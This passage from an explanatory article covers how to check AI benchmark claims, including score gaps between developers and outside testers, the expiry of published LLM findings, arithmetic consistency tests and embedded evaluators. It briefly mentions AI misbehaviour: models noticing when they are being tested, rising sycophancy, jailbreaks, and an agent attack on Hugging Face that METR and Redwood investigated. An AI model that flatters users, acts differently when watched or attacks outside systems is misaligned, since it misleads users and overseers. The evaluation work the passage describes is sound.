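Independent testing provides evidence that the model had changed. ARC Prize tested the released version of o3 on its own puzzles and found it clearly weaker than the December preview, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. In *OpenAI’s dirty December o3 demo doesn’t readily replicate*, the AI critic Gary Marcus reports that the released version's best stable result was 56%, at medium reasoning effort, compared with the 75% that OpenAI had advertised. At high effort, fewer than half the tasks returned any result before ARC Prize had used up a test budget of more than $50,000. The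 comparison is therefore incomplete, because the setting most likely to match the December score never produced a full set of results.

Several things changed at once, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each contributed. To find out, OpenAI could run the December version on the later problems with Epoch AI's code, then change one part of the set-up at a time. When a developer demonstrates one version of a model and releases another, outsiders cannot replicate its claim. The same problem arose with Meta's Llama 4 on a chatbot leaderboard.

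OpenAI's access to the benchmark raised a separate concern. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the questions and had access to their solutions, except for 50 questions that Epoch AI held back. This access doesn't show that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers. The held-back questions can help check this, because a model that had learned the answers should do noticeably worse on them than on equally difficult questions from the rest of the set.

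### Terminal-Bench in 2026

The two scores tend to be closer in more recent pairs. Terminal-Bench has several of these pairs, although they come from two versions of the test and some are available only from secondary sources. In the table, a positive gap means the developer reported the higher score.

| Version | Model | Developer's score | Other score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | GPT-5.5 | 82.7% | 73.2% (Vals AI) | 9.5 |
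| 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.4% | 68.5% (Vals AI) | 0.9 |
| 2.0 | GPT-5.2-Codex | 64.0% | 64.7% (Anthropic) | −0.7 |
| 2.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8% | 85.8% (Vals AI) | 3.0 |
| 2.1 | Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 84.3% (OpenAI) | 3.7 |
| 2.1 | Claude Fable 5 | 84.3% | 83.4% (OpenAI) | 0.9 |
| 2.1 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.7% | 78.9% (OpenAI) | 3.8 |

The outside scores in the first, second and fourth rows come from *Terminal-Bench 2.0* and *Terminal-Bench 2.1* by Vals AI, a company that tests models. It used the Terminus 2 harness for all three. *Terminal-Bench Hard*, by There's AI For That, lists the developers' scores for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. Despite its title, its other entries include three scores that companies published for version 2.0. The remaining pairs come from a personal web page, *Opus 4.6 vs GPT Codex 5.3 vs GPT 5.4*, and from R&D World's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores* (2026).

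The developer's score is higher in six of the seven pairs, and the median gap is 3.0 points. Only the gap for GPT-5.5 exceeds the 5-point threshold from the Evaluation Cards audit. Seven pairs that happened to be available can't establish a typical gap, especially since four of them compare the same two companies' figures.

The harness may explain the largest gap. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 in Codex, its own coding agent, while Anthropic used Terminus 2, the harness that Vals AI also uses. If both companies kept using those harnesses, Vals AI tested Opus 4.7 in the same harness as Anthropic and got a similar score, but tested GPT-5.5 in a different harness from OpenAI and got a much lower one. Different harnesses don't always produce a large gap, though. Anthropic and OpenAI used different ones for GPT-5.2-Codex, and their scores were less than a point apart.

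The three Claude models on version 2.1 scored lower in OpenAI's table than in Anthropic's results. This is consistent with each company getting the most out of its own models, but OpenAI may have copied the scores from another source. Chance or safeguards could also produce gaps of this size. R&D World notes that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, yet Anthropic's scores for them differ by 3.7 points.

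Replicators also need to check the benchmark's version number. Opus 4.8 scored 70.0% in Vals AI's run of version 2.0 and 78.9% in OpenAI's table for version 2.1. Someone who missed the version difference could mistake the gap in scores for a disagreement between the testers.

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis moved its index of model performance to Terminal-Bench 4.0. It measured 56% for GPT-6 Astra running in Codex, compared with 37% for GPT-5.6 Sol (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Version 4.0 has 66 tasks, according to Terminal-Bench, so each task is worth 1.5 points. If two scores near 56% came from independent samples of this size, they would have to differ by about 17 points for the difference to be statistically significant. A paired comparison could detect a smaller difference, but only if both testers published their results for each task.

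Outside measurements can confirm every score a developer reports without showing that it chose representative tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 72.6% to 65.7% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. But on GDPval-AA v2, which adapts OpenAI's own dataset of professional tasks, Artificial Analysis found that Astra scored about 45 Elo points below Sol, which means it would win about 44% of direct comparisons under the usual Elo formula. Astra also used 24 steps per task, against Sol's 45. Both results can be right, because the two tests measure different skills.

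### Outside scores can be wrong too

Outside evaluators have less reason than developers to exaggerate a model's score, but they may also have less reliable access to the model and less time to fix problems. When Epoch AI tested Grok 4 on the hardest part of FrontierMath in July 2025, network errors and timeouts affected 8 of the 48 problems. Epoch AI scored these as they were, and they generally counted as wrong. The published score was 2%, or one problem. If Grok 4 had also solved all eight affected problems, its score would have been 19%. That is very unlikely for such hard problems, but the published margin of error of 2 points doesn't include the uncertainty from these errors.

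The same problem had less effect on Gemini 3 Pro. It scored 38% on the 290 easier problems. Ten of these were counted as wrong after repeated errors, so its score could have been at most 41%. Epoch AI published these counts, so readers can calculate such limits.

A third-party score also isn't always fully independent. xAI paid Epoch AI to evaluate Grok and provided computing credits, though Epoch AI reports that it kept full editorial control. According to Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*, OpenAI ran ChatGPT Agent on FrontierMath and Epoch AI graded the answers. Readers therefore don't have to rely on OpenAI for the grading, but they still have to trust its account of how it ran the model.

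### Joint tests by companies and governments

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models. Anthropic examined GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI examined Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company used its own safety tests, and both relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

In OpenAI's tests for made-up facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often but made more mistakes. The ranking therefore depends on how a scoring rule weighs a refusal against a wrong answer, and a company could favour its own models by choosing that rule.

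The exercise gave each company an outside assessment of its models, but it didn't replicate published scores. To do that, Anthropic would have had to run OpenAI's tests on OpenAI's models and compare the results with OpenAI's own, and OpenAI would have had to do the same with Anthropic's tests and models.

Government AI institutes have come closer to having several teams run the same test. In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes jointly tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. In a second exercise, a larger group of institutes tested two open-weight models in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that the models' safeguards varied between languages, and that the language model grading the answers matched human reviewers more closely in some languages than in others. If two national teams get different scores in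 different languages, they therefore need to check the grading before concluding that the model behaves differently.

The third exercise tested AI agents, with Singapore leading the work on data leaks and fraud and the United Kingdom leading the work on cybersecurity. Its report, *Improving methodologies for agentic evaluations across domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), focuses more on problems with the testing methods than on the models' scores. These exercises can help teams design comparable tests, but they don't provide a general rate of agreement between testers. To measure that rate, several teams could run the same agent independently and then each grade every transcript, which would separate differences in scoring from differences between runs.

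## Repeating findings on later models

When a published effect fails to appear in a newer model, the original result may have been wrong, or it may have been right about the models of its time but not about newer ones. In the second case the finding has expired, which is different from a failed replication because the original study measured a real effect. To tell the two apart, replicators have to run the same test on both the original model and the new ones.

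| Original model, tested again | Later models | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the effect | Show the effect | The finding replicates and still holds |
| Shows the effect | Don't show it | The finding has expired |
| Doesn't show it | Don't show it | The original result was probably wrong |
| Doesn't show it | Show the effect | The original result fails to replicate, although newer models do have the effect |
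| Unavailable | Don't show it | Expiry and error are both possible |

Whether a finding can become outdated depends on its wording. "In 2023, ChatGPT invented 55% of the works it cited" stays true if it was true then, but "language models invent most of their citations" may not. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) uses the term "claim currency" for how well a conclusion holds up after models and tools change. One paper in its audit of 40 records came out three days after acceptance, but the newest model it used was already about 287 days old.

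Some general claims go beyond their evidence when they are published. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) discusses a journal paper from April 2026 which concluded that doctoral students consistently outperform generative AI on certain exam questions. The paper tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and acknowledges this limitation. Its result may be right about GPT-4o, but it is not evidence about the newer models available when the paper appeared.

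### When the original model is gone

The last row of the table applies when the original model has been withdrawn, which can happen within months. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) names 15 models, and ten of them no longer accepted queries on 17 August 2026. One of the ten was Gemma 3 12B, but anyone can download its weights, so a group with suitable hardware could still repeat the test without the hosted copy. Replicators can't do this with a closed model because its weights aren't available.

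Model withdrawal also affects studies that compare several generations of models. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) covers OpenAI's models from GPT-4 onwards, but only the versions still accessible on 13 September 2026, so OpenAI's decisions about what to keep online determined where the series could begin. For the open models from Meta and Alibaba, the study recorded a code identifying the exact weights, so others can run the same files later.

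Replicators who can't access the original model can test an open-weight model from the same period. If that model shows the effect and newer ones don't, that is evidence that the finding held for older models but no longer does, though the substitute may differ from the original in other ways.

Even a comparison of two working versions can mislead. The prime-number test that Michaelov and colleagues cite comes from a 2023 study by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, in which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) found that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but saw no evidence that it had lost any ability. *LLMs are getting dumber and we have no idea why* recounts that GPT-4 went from almost always guessing "prime" in March to almost always guessing "composite" in June. This switch can't fully explain the scores, because always giving one answer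 and then always giving the other would produce accuracies that add up to about 100%, and these add up to 135%. But the new default answer probably accounts for part of the apparent decline.

### Fifty findings on twenty models

Zou later studied more broadly how long findings last. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about how language models behave, on topics including reasoning, flattery, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), long texts and cultural bias. The findings date from late 2022 to late 2025, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which summarises a report in *Nature*.

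The method has four steps:

1. Run the same set-up for each finding on 20 models, large and small, open and closed, which eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026.
2. Express each model's result as a relative effect size, e. A value of 1 means that the effect is as strong as in the original paper, and 0 means that it is gone.
3. Fit a trend line to e against the models' release dates.
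4. Read off the line's value on 30 September 2026. If it is 0.2 or less, the finding has expired. Otherwise it has weakened, persisted or strengthened.

One of the 50 findings comes from a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder. They asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, for short literature reviews and tried to find every work it cited. They concluded that 55% of the citations were fake. For a simple rate like this, the relative effect size amounts to

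e = share of fake citations in the new model / 55%

A model that invents 22% of its citations has an e of 0.4, and the finding expires once the trend line implies a rate of 11% or less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the line is

e(t) = 0.45 − 0.015t

where t is the number of months since July 2024. It falls to 0.2 after about 17 months, in late 2025, and to 0.06 by September 2026. Queen and Zou would then classify the finding as expired and date the expiry to late 2025. In their actual tests, recent models such as GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented citations, and the finding did expire. Some models still invent them, which the rule allows because the verdict depends on the line and not on any single model.

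### Which findings lasted

| Verdict | Findings | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters; overlooking facts in the middle of a long text; inventing citations; giving up a correct answer when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Failing to infer "B is A" after learning "A is B"; losing track of instructions over several messages; inventing names of software packages; falling for jailbreaks |
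| Persisted | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Favouring its own text when acting as a judge; praising whatever the user prefers; picking "random" numbers unevenly |

Most findings that models lacked an ability no longer held on later models, while findings about models' preferences lasted longer. This makes sense because developers compete on ability, and a preference for pleasing the user may even help a product. Differences between research areas are less clear. Three of the ten findings about models as judges and reviewers persisted or strengthened, compared with eight of the other 40, but with so few findings this difference could easily be due to chance.

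A finding described as "expired" may have reversed rather than disappeared. Earlier models preferred abstracts written by AI to those written by people. Queen and Zou count this finding as expired, but their trend line crosses zero, so newer models may prefer abstracts written by people.

UA.News reports an average of about 16 months from publication to expiry. The tendency to overcomplicate simple maths problems lasted a month and a half, while the tendency to disproportionately describe Black women as resilient lasted more than three years. The average understates how long a typical finding lasts because it leaves out the 28 that haven't expired, the most recent of which have had less than a year to do so.

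Researchers have repeated at least one similar finding of their own on later models. Philippe Laban and his team reported that models do much worse when a user spreads a task over several messages instead of giving it all at once. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the loss shrank from 39% to 33% in models from GPT-5 onwards. That gives an e of about 0.85, so the effect barely weakened, although some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks.

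Queen and Zou put their study online on 2 November 2026 without peer review, so no referee has checked how they turned 50 different published results into comparable effect sizes. Turner defends the choice because the results might have been out of date after months of review.

### Why a finding might only seem to expire

The calculation of e ignores error in the original estimate. If GPT-3.5's true rate of fake citations had been 40% and chance had raised the published figure to 55%, a later model that behaved identically would have an e of only 0.73. Widely cited findings are probably more likely to be exaggerated by chance, because surprising results attract citations and exaggerated results are more surprising. This error could change a finding's classification from "persisted" to "weakened", but it would have to be very large to push e below 0.2 for an unchanged effect.

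An error in the original study could do so more easily, and the panel of 20 models can't rule that out for the older findings. GPT-3.5 came out well before July 2024, so none of the 20 results shows whether it invented 55% of its citations. For any single finding, the reproduction checks that Queen and Zou publish with their metrics therefore matter more than the trend line. Only a check that recovers the original effect on the original model, or one close to it, supports the conclusion that the finding has expired rather than that it was wrong from the start.

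Choosing widely cited findings may also make expiry look more common than it is, because developers know about famous failures and can train against them. In *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (Axios, 2026), Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist at Florida International University, says that AI companies spend their time "producing models that respond to observed problems". If a company fixes the general problem, the finding has expired. But a model may have learned only the published examples, such as the number of r's in "strawberry". Replicators can test for this by writing new questions of the same kind. If the effect remains on the new questions but not on the published ones, only the old test has expired. Less famous failures may last longer, so the 44% is not an estimate for published findings in general. Even for a random sample of 50, the 95% interval would run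 from about 30% to 58%.

Reusing the original prompts keeps the test constant, but a newer model may respond differently to the same wording. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) covers models that judge whether a document answers a search query. After the upgrade from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, exact agreement with the reference labels on one dataset fell from 55.8% to 35.6% with one prompting method and rose from 39.0% to 45.1% with another. A study that used only one of the methods would have reported only the decline or only the improvement. The problem is worse for jailbreaks, since an old attack may fail on a model that a new attack would defeat.

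The same comparison casts doubt on straight trend lines. Llama and Gemini Flash Lite improved fairly steadily as judges, Gemini Flash improved and then levelled off, and Qwen's performance went up and down. A single line through models from many developers can hide such patterns. It also can't distinguish a steady decline from a sudden drop after one change in training, and these would give different expiry dates. Publishing e for every model, along with the line, lets readers see which occurred.

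If people grade the answers, their standards may change too. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analyses votes from a site where people compare the answers of two models. Raters became harsher over time towards models that had not changed. For pairs of dated OpenAI or Anthropic versions, the increase was 1.41 percentage points a month, which would add up to about 21 points over 15 months. Replicators can correct for this drift by mixing saved answers from the original model with the new ones and having the same people grade both.

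### Fabricated citations in other set-ups

How far the citation finding has expired depends on the task. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, a test that asks difficult questions, each with two follow-ups. On its research questions, Claude Opus 4.5 had a reference error rate of 38.6% without web search and 7% with it. Dividing these rates by the original 55% would give an e of 0.70 and 0.13, putting the same model on opposite sides of the threshold. The comparison is rough because HalluHard's questions differ from Walters and Wilder's, and newer models may do better.

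With web search, 29.5% of Opus 4.5's answers still failed a check of whether the source supported the claim. A model that has stopped inventing sources can therefore still misreport what real ones contain.

Strict instructions may also increase errors. *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Davis and Mahmoud, 2026) tested four systems, including Gemini 3 and ChatGPT 5.1, on writing academic-style documents. Documents written under stricter citation requirements had more invalid or inconsistent references, but the study covered only 36 documents.

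Fake citations in print can become more common even when the newest models behave better. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports that their rate in biomedical papers has risen more than twelvefold since 2023. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University told *Nature* that the probable cause is wider use of language models, including older ones.

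### Findings about internals

Queen and Zou tested only what models write. Apparently no comparable study has followed findings about features or circuits through successive generations of models. Dotsinski and colleagues' extension to Llama 3.1 8B, for example, covers only one later model, so it can't show a trend.

Such a study would take more work than sending an old prompt to a new model, because researchers would have to train a new SAE or search for the circuit again in every model. A failure to replicate could then come from the SAE or the search method. They would also need a version of e, which for a circuit claim could be how much disabling the few most important heads weakens the behaviour, divided by the same figure for the original model. But a new model might do the task with different components and still have an e of 1, so researchers would have to check separately whether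 the mechanism is the same.

In one respect, it is easier to tell whether a finding about internals has expired, because most of these findings concern open-weight models, which outsiders can still run years later. GPT-2's weights don't change, so a claim about two named heads in it can't expire, though it may have been wrong from the start. Only the broader claim that language models work this way can expire, and replicators can check that by testing the old and new models side by side.

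The study of AI-assisted scientific writing already uses a suitable series of open models, one from each generation of Llama since 3.1 and of Qwen since 2.5. The chosen models from Qwen3 to Qwen3.8 all have roughly 30 billion parameters, so differences between them would not simply reflect size. The Qwen2.5 model has 72 billion, so including it would mix the effects of age and size.

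## Checking a result without the raw data

A reader who has neither the model nor the item-level results can still check the published numbers against each other, starting with checks that need only arithmetic.

### Which percentages are possible

*The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) introduced a simple check for psychology papers. GRIM stands for granularity-related inconsistency of means. If 20 people each give a whole-number rating, the ratings add up to a whole number, so their mean must be a multiple of 0.05. A reported mean of 3.48 is therefore impossible. *GRIM*, a guide to the statistics package scrutiny, explains that the same test works for percentages. For a test with n right-or-wrong questions, the reader can check whether 100 × k/n rounds to the reported score for some whole number k.

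OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. According to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 量子位 (QbitAI), Tier 4 has 43 problems. But 42 correct answers out of 43 would round to 97.7%, and 41 would round to 95.3%.

There are several harmless explanations. OpenAI could have cut off 97.67% after the first decimal instead of rounding it. It could have left out one problem and scored 41 out of 42, which is 97.6%. It could also have averaged several runs, although an average that rounds to 97.6% would take at least 19 complete runs. The other scores in the same row of OpenAI's table help narrow this down. The table below shows how many correct answers would produce each score.

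| Model | Reported score | Out of 43 | Out of 42 | Out of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | None | 41 | 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | None | None | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% | None | None | 36 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% | None | None | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | None | None | None |

Four of the five scores fit a total of 41 problems. According to Epoch AI's documentation, two of the 43 problems are public, and its scores cover only the private ones unless it states otherwise. It treated the previous version of Tier 4 the same way, scoring models on 48 of the 50 problems. Astra therefore probably solved 40 of the 41, but this is an inference because OpenAI ran the GPT models itself and its table gives no counts.

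Sol's 83.0% still doesn't fit, since 34 out of 41 is 82.9%. Someone may have rounded the score to 83% and added the decimal later. Averaging is a less likely explanation, because it would take at least 20 runs.

So the failed test led to an exclusion rule on another organisation's website, and it gave no reason to think Astra's score was wrong. A passed test also means little when there are 1,000 questions or more, because every one-decimal percentage is then possible and the test can't fail. With 41 questions, only 42 of the 1,001 one-decimal percentages from 0 to 100 are possible, so the test would catch nearly every typing error.

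Averages over several runs weaken the test in the same way. Five of the six GPQA Diamond scores in OpenAI's table could not come from a single run of its 198 questions. Sol's 94.6%, for example, lies between 187 correct answers (94.4%) and 188 (94.9%). All six scores would fit an average of four runs, but so would about four fifths of all percentages with one decimal place.

An extension called GRIMMER also tests standard deviations, according to scrutiny's *GRIMMER basics*. It suits ratings on a scale, such as a judge model's marks for essays. Suppose a paper reports four whole-number ratings with a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.15. The ratings must then add up to 10 and their squares to 29. But a whole number and its square are either both odd or both even, so the same must be true of the two totals. Since 10 is even and 29 is odd, no four whole-number ratings could produce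 these figures.

### Rebuilding counts and comparisons

Once readers have recovered the counts, they can repeat some of the original statistics. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38% of the 48 private problems in the old Tier 4. The model solved 25% of the 28 problems whose statements and solutions OpenAI had access to, and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI held back. That makes 7 and 11 problems, or 18 out of 48, which is 37.5% and rounds to the reported score.

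The model did worse on the problems that OpenAI could see, which is the opposite of what we would expect if it had learned their solutions. Epoch AI does not consider the difference significant, and Fisher's exact test supports this, with a p-value of about 0.07. The usual approximation gives a z-value of 2.1 and a p-value of about 0.03, which would make the difference significant, but it is less suitable for such small groups.

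Readers can also use counts from separate runs to work out their overlap. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems in total. It must have solved 6 + 6 − 8 = 4 problems in both runs and two more in each, which is the item-level information needed for a paired comparison.

Two models' overall scores usually aren't enough for a paired comparison, but they can be when one of them is near 100%. The Tier 4 table is an example, assuming each model ran once on the same 41 problems. Astra missed only one problem, so Fable 5.1 can have solved at most one that Astra didn't. Since Astra solved four more than Fable 5.1, the problems that only one of them solved must have split 4 to 0 or 5 to 1 in Astra's favour. The exact p-values are 0.13 and 0.22, so the difference is not significant either way. Against Opus 5, the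 split must be 10 to 0 or 11 to 1, and both are significant (p < 0.01).

Even the gap to Opus 5 is somewhat uncertain. OpenAI's table gives each model's best score at any effort setting, so the scores may partly reflect luck. Other reports also differ slightly. 量子位 gives Fable 5 a score of 90.2% instead of 87.8%, a difference of one problem out of 41.

### Charts, tables and footnotes

Some results appear only in a chart. To read a value, the reader needs the positions of two known points on the axis. Suppose that 0% lies at pixel 600 of the image and 100% at pixel 100, counting from the top, and a bar ends at pixel 210. Its value is

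100 × (600 − 210) / (600 − 100) = 78.0%

A reader can estimate a score from a published bar chart by measuring the bar's height in pixels. Suppose a bar measures about 78%, and an error of one pixel changes this by only 0.2 points. On a test of 41 questions, neighbouring scores are 2.4 points apart, so the bar must stand for 32 correct answers. On a logarithmic axis, the reader has to interpolate between logarithms, so the point halfway between 1 hour and 10 hours is 3.2 hours, not 5.5.

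Authors don't always state whether their error bars show one standard error or a 95% interval. Recalculating the standard error often settles this. When Epoch AI reported that Grok 4 had solved 1 of 48 problems, it gave a margin of 2 points. The standard error for that result is 2.1 points, so the margin is one standard error, and a 95% interval would be about twice as wide.

The next step is to compare the text with the tables, footnotes and appendices. In OpenAI's announcement, Astra's Tier 4 score is 98% in the text and 97.6% in the table, which is only rounding. The table's ARC-AGI-3 row is more misleading because it sets Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, although the scores come from different harnesses. OpenAI discloses only in a footnote that Astra ran in OpenAI's own harness.

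Footnote marks can also corrupt numbers copied from a table as plain text. In the ARC-AGI-3 row, the mark after Astra's score can merge with the next cell and turn Sol's 7.8% into 17.8%.

Small contradictions are common even in careful work. Reuel and colleagues report 10 interviews and 101,843 results in the abstract of *Evaluation Cards*, but 12 interviews and 101,955 results in the introduction. They probably updated one passage but not the other. The 0.1% difference in the number of results can't affect their conclusions, but it would matter to someone trying to rebuild the exact dataset.

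### Combining several reports

If several groups have tested the same claim, a reader can combine their published scores in a meta-analysis. The simplest kind is a weighted average that gives more weight to the more precise results:

pooled score = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = 1/SEᵢ²

Suppose that three groups test the same model, each with its own newly written questions of the same type (the numbers are invented).

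| Group | Questions | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 80% | 2.8 points |
| B | 400 | 75% | 2.2 points |
| C | 400 | 68% | 2.3 points |

The pooled score is 73.7%, with a standard error of 1.4 points. This calculation assumes that all three groups measured the same true value and that their scores differ only by chance. To test the assumption, the reader computes

Q = Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − pooled score)² = 11.3

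If the groups differed only by chance, Q would average about 2, one less than the number of groups. I², the share of the variation that chance does not explain, is (Q − 2)/Q, or 82%. Statisticians call variation beyond chance heterogeneity.

A random-effects model allows for variation between groups by assuming that each group's set-up has its own true score. A common method puts the standard deviation of these true scores at 5.2 points. The average then becomes 74.2%, and its standard error more than doubles to 3.3 points. Three groups are too few to estimate the spread well, so even this standard error understates the uncertainty.

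The formulas also assume that the groups' errors are independent. If all three had used the same 198 questions, pooling would reduce the noise between runs but not the uncertainty from the choice of questions. A score that one company copied from another's report adds no information, and Türkoğlu found that such copying is common. A reader should therefore trace every score to the run that produced it before pooling.

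If the groups tested under different conditions, the average may not mean anything. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%, average 81.3%, which doesn't describe the model's performance in either harness. If ten more groups repeated the test in OpenAI's harness, the average would rise even though the model hadn't changed. For the same reason, the detection rates from the concept-injection experiments can't be pooled either.

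If every report tested the same two models in its own harness, the reader can pool the differences between the two models' scores instead of the scores themselves. Subtracting one score from the other cancels some of the harness's effect, but only if the harness helps both models about equally. That assumption would be risky on ARC-AGI-3, where the benefit depends on how well a model uses saved reasoning.

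### Private tests and checkable proofs

Someone outside the company can't use arithmetic to check whether a model gave the answers behind a score. They need access to the model, its records or a proof.

| Kind of access | What it can establish | What readers still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| An outside body runs a private test | How the model does on questions it is unlikely to have seen | The harness and grading, and that the questions have not leaked |
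| Evaluators work inside the company | Whether internal records support the company's claims | That the evaluators saw the relevant records and could publish what they found |
| The company shares transcripts or item-level results | Whether the grading and averages are right | That the files are complete and come from the stated model |
| The company supplies a cryptographic proof | That a particular set of weights produced the outputs | That the test is sound and that customers get the same weights |

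Epoch AI and ARC Prize already routinely run private tests on new models. To test a closed model, they usually have to send their questions to the developer's servers, so the questions can't stay completely secret. The developer may also have seen some of the questions already, as happened with FrontierMath.

A newer benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* by Adamczewski and Bloom, removes the need to trust the grading. It contains 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a formal language that lets software check every step. Anyone who has the proof file can run that check without access to the model. Five AI systems were tested, each with a budget of $300 per problem. One of them, Astra, scored 3%, which was two problems according to 量子位. Readers still have to trust that the formal statements match the original conjectures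 and that the model worked without human help.

Few findings come with such a proof. A score on a set of customer-service tasks does not, and neither does a claim about Claude's activations.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders have traditionally tested a model shortly before its release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that this is too late and too narrow, because a company may use a model internally long before releasing it, many risks depend on the company's own procedures, and a model may detect that it is being tested. Apollo Research has an interest in this argument, because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself.

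In a trial of closer access, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more non-public information and more editorial independence for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) than in earlier outside evaluations. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, both companies signed the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that commits them to working with outside auditors or evaluators.

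Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for this work and has run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture would probably not meet.

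The arrangement with METR, a nonprofit, goes further. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and its practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may question these redactions in public without revealing what was removed.

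Anthropic plans three levels of access:

1. Evaluators carry out a narrow investigation and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at this level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
2. Evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.
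3. Evaluators have employee-like access and similar publication rights to the second level. METR is at this level.

The meaning of a favourable review depends on its level. At the first level, Anthropic could in principle withhold approval from a critical review, so a published one may not be typical of what evaluators found. At the third level, the main risk is that the relevant evidence was redacted or was in an area METR could not access. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and that assessments disclose any limits on access.

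OpenAI followed on 16 November by reaching agreements with four assessors, including Apollo Research, Goodfire and METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements provide less than the employee-level access Altman had pledged. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, so it may extend them.

Evaluators also depend on staff who are willing to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and attributes the dismissals to violations of its rules on sensitive information. One of those two employees says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak to third parties.

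Embedded access could remove the biggest obstacle to testing claims about closed models. For example, an evaluator inside Anthropic could run the missing comparison between real injections and gaslight prompts on Claude. But METR's task at Anthropic is to assess risk, not to repeat published research, and the ban on seeing the architecture might make it harder to check claims about particular components.

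### Shared transcripts and cryptographic proofs

Sharing records is less demanding than having outsiders work on site. An outside group with transcripts can regrade the answers and look for cheating. METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR's proposed method for such investigations combines transcripts with staff interviews and a study of how the model was trained.

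A company could still leave out embarrassing transcripts or edit them. A cryptographic hash makes later changes detectable. It is a short code computed from a file, and in practice nobody can find a different file with the same code. The check has three steps:

1. The company publishes a hash of every transcript as soon as the run ends.
2. The outside group picks some of the transcripts at random.
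3. The company hands over those transcripts, and the group checks that they match their hashes and grades them again.

If the company graded a fraction f of the answers wrongly, the chance that a random sample of k transcripts misses every wrong grade is about (1 − f)ᵏ. With f at 5%, a sample of 59 would catch at least one wrong grade 95% of the time. The hashes don't help if the company invented the transcripts before publishing the hashes, or ran the test ten times and published hashes for only the best run.

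To show that the stated model produced the answers, the company would have to include the model in the proof. It first publishes a hash of the weights. After the test, it produces a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. Here the statement would be:

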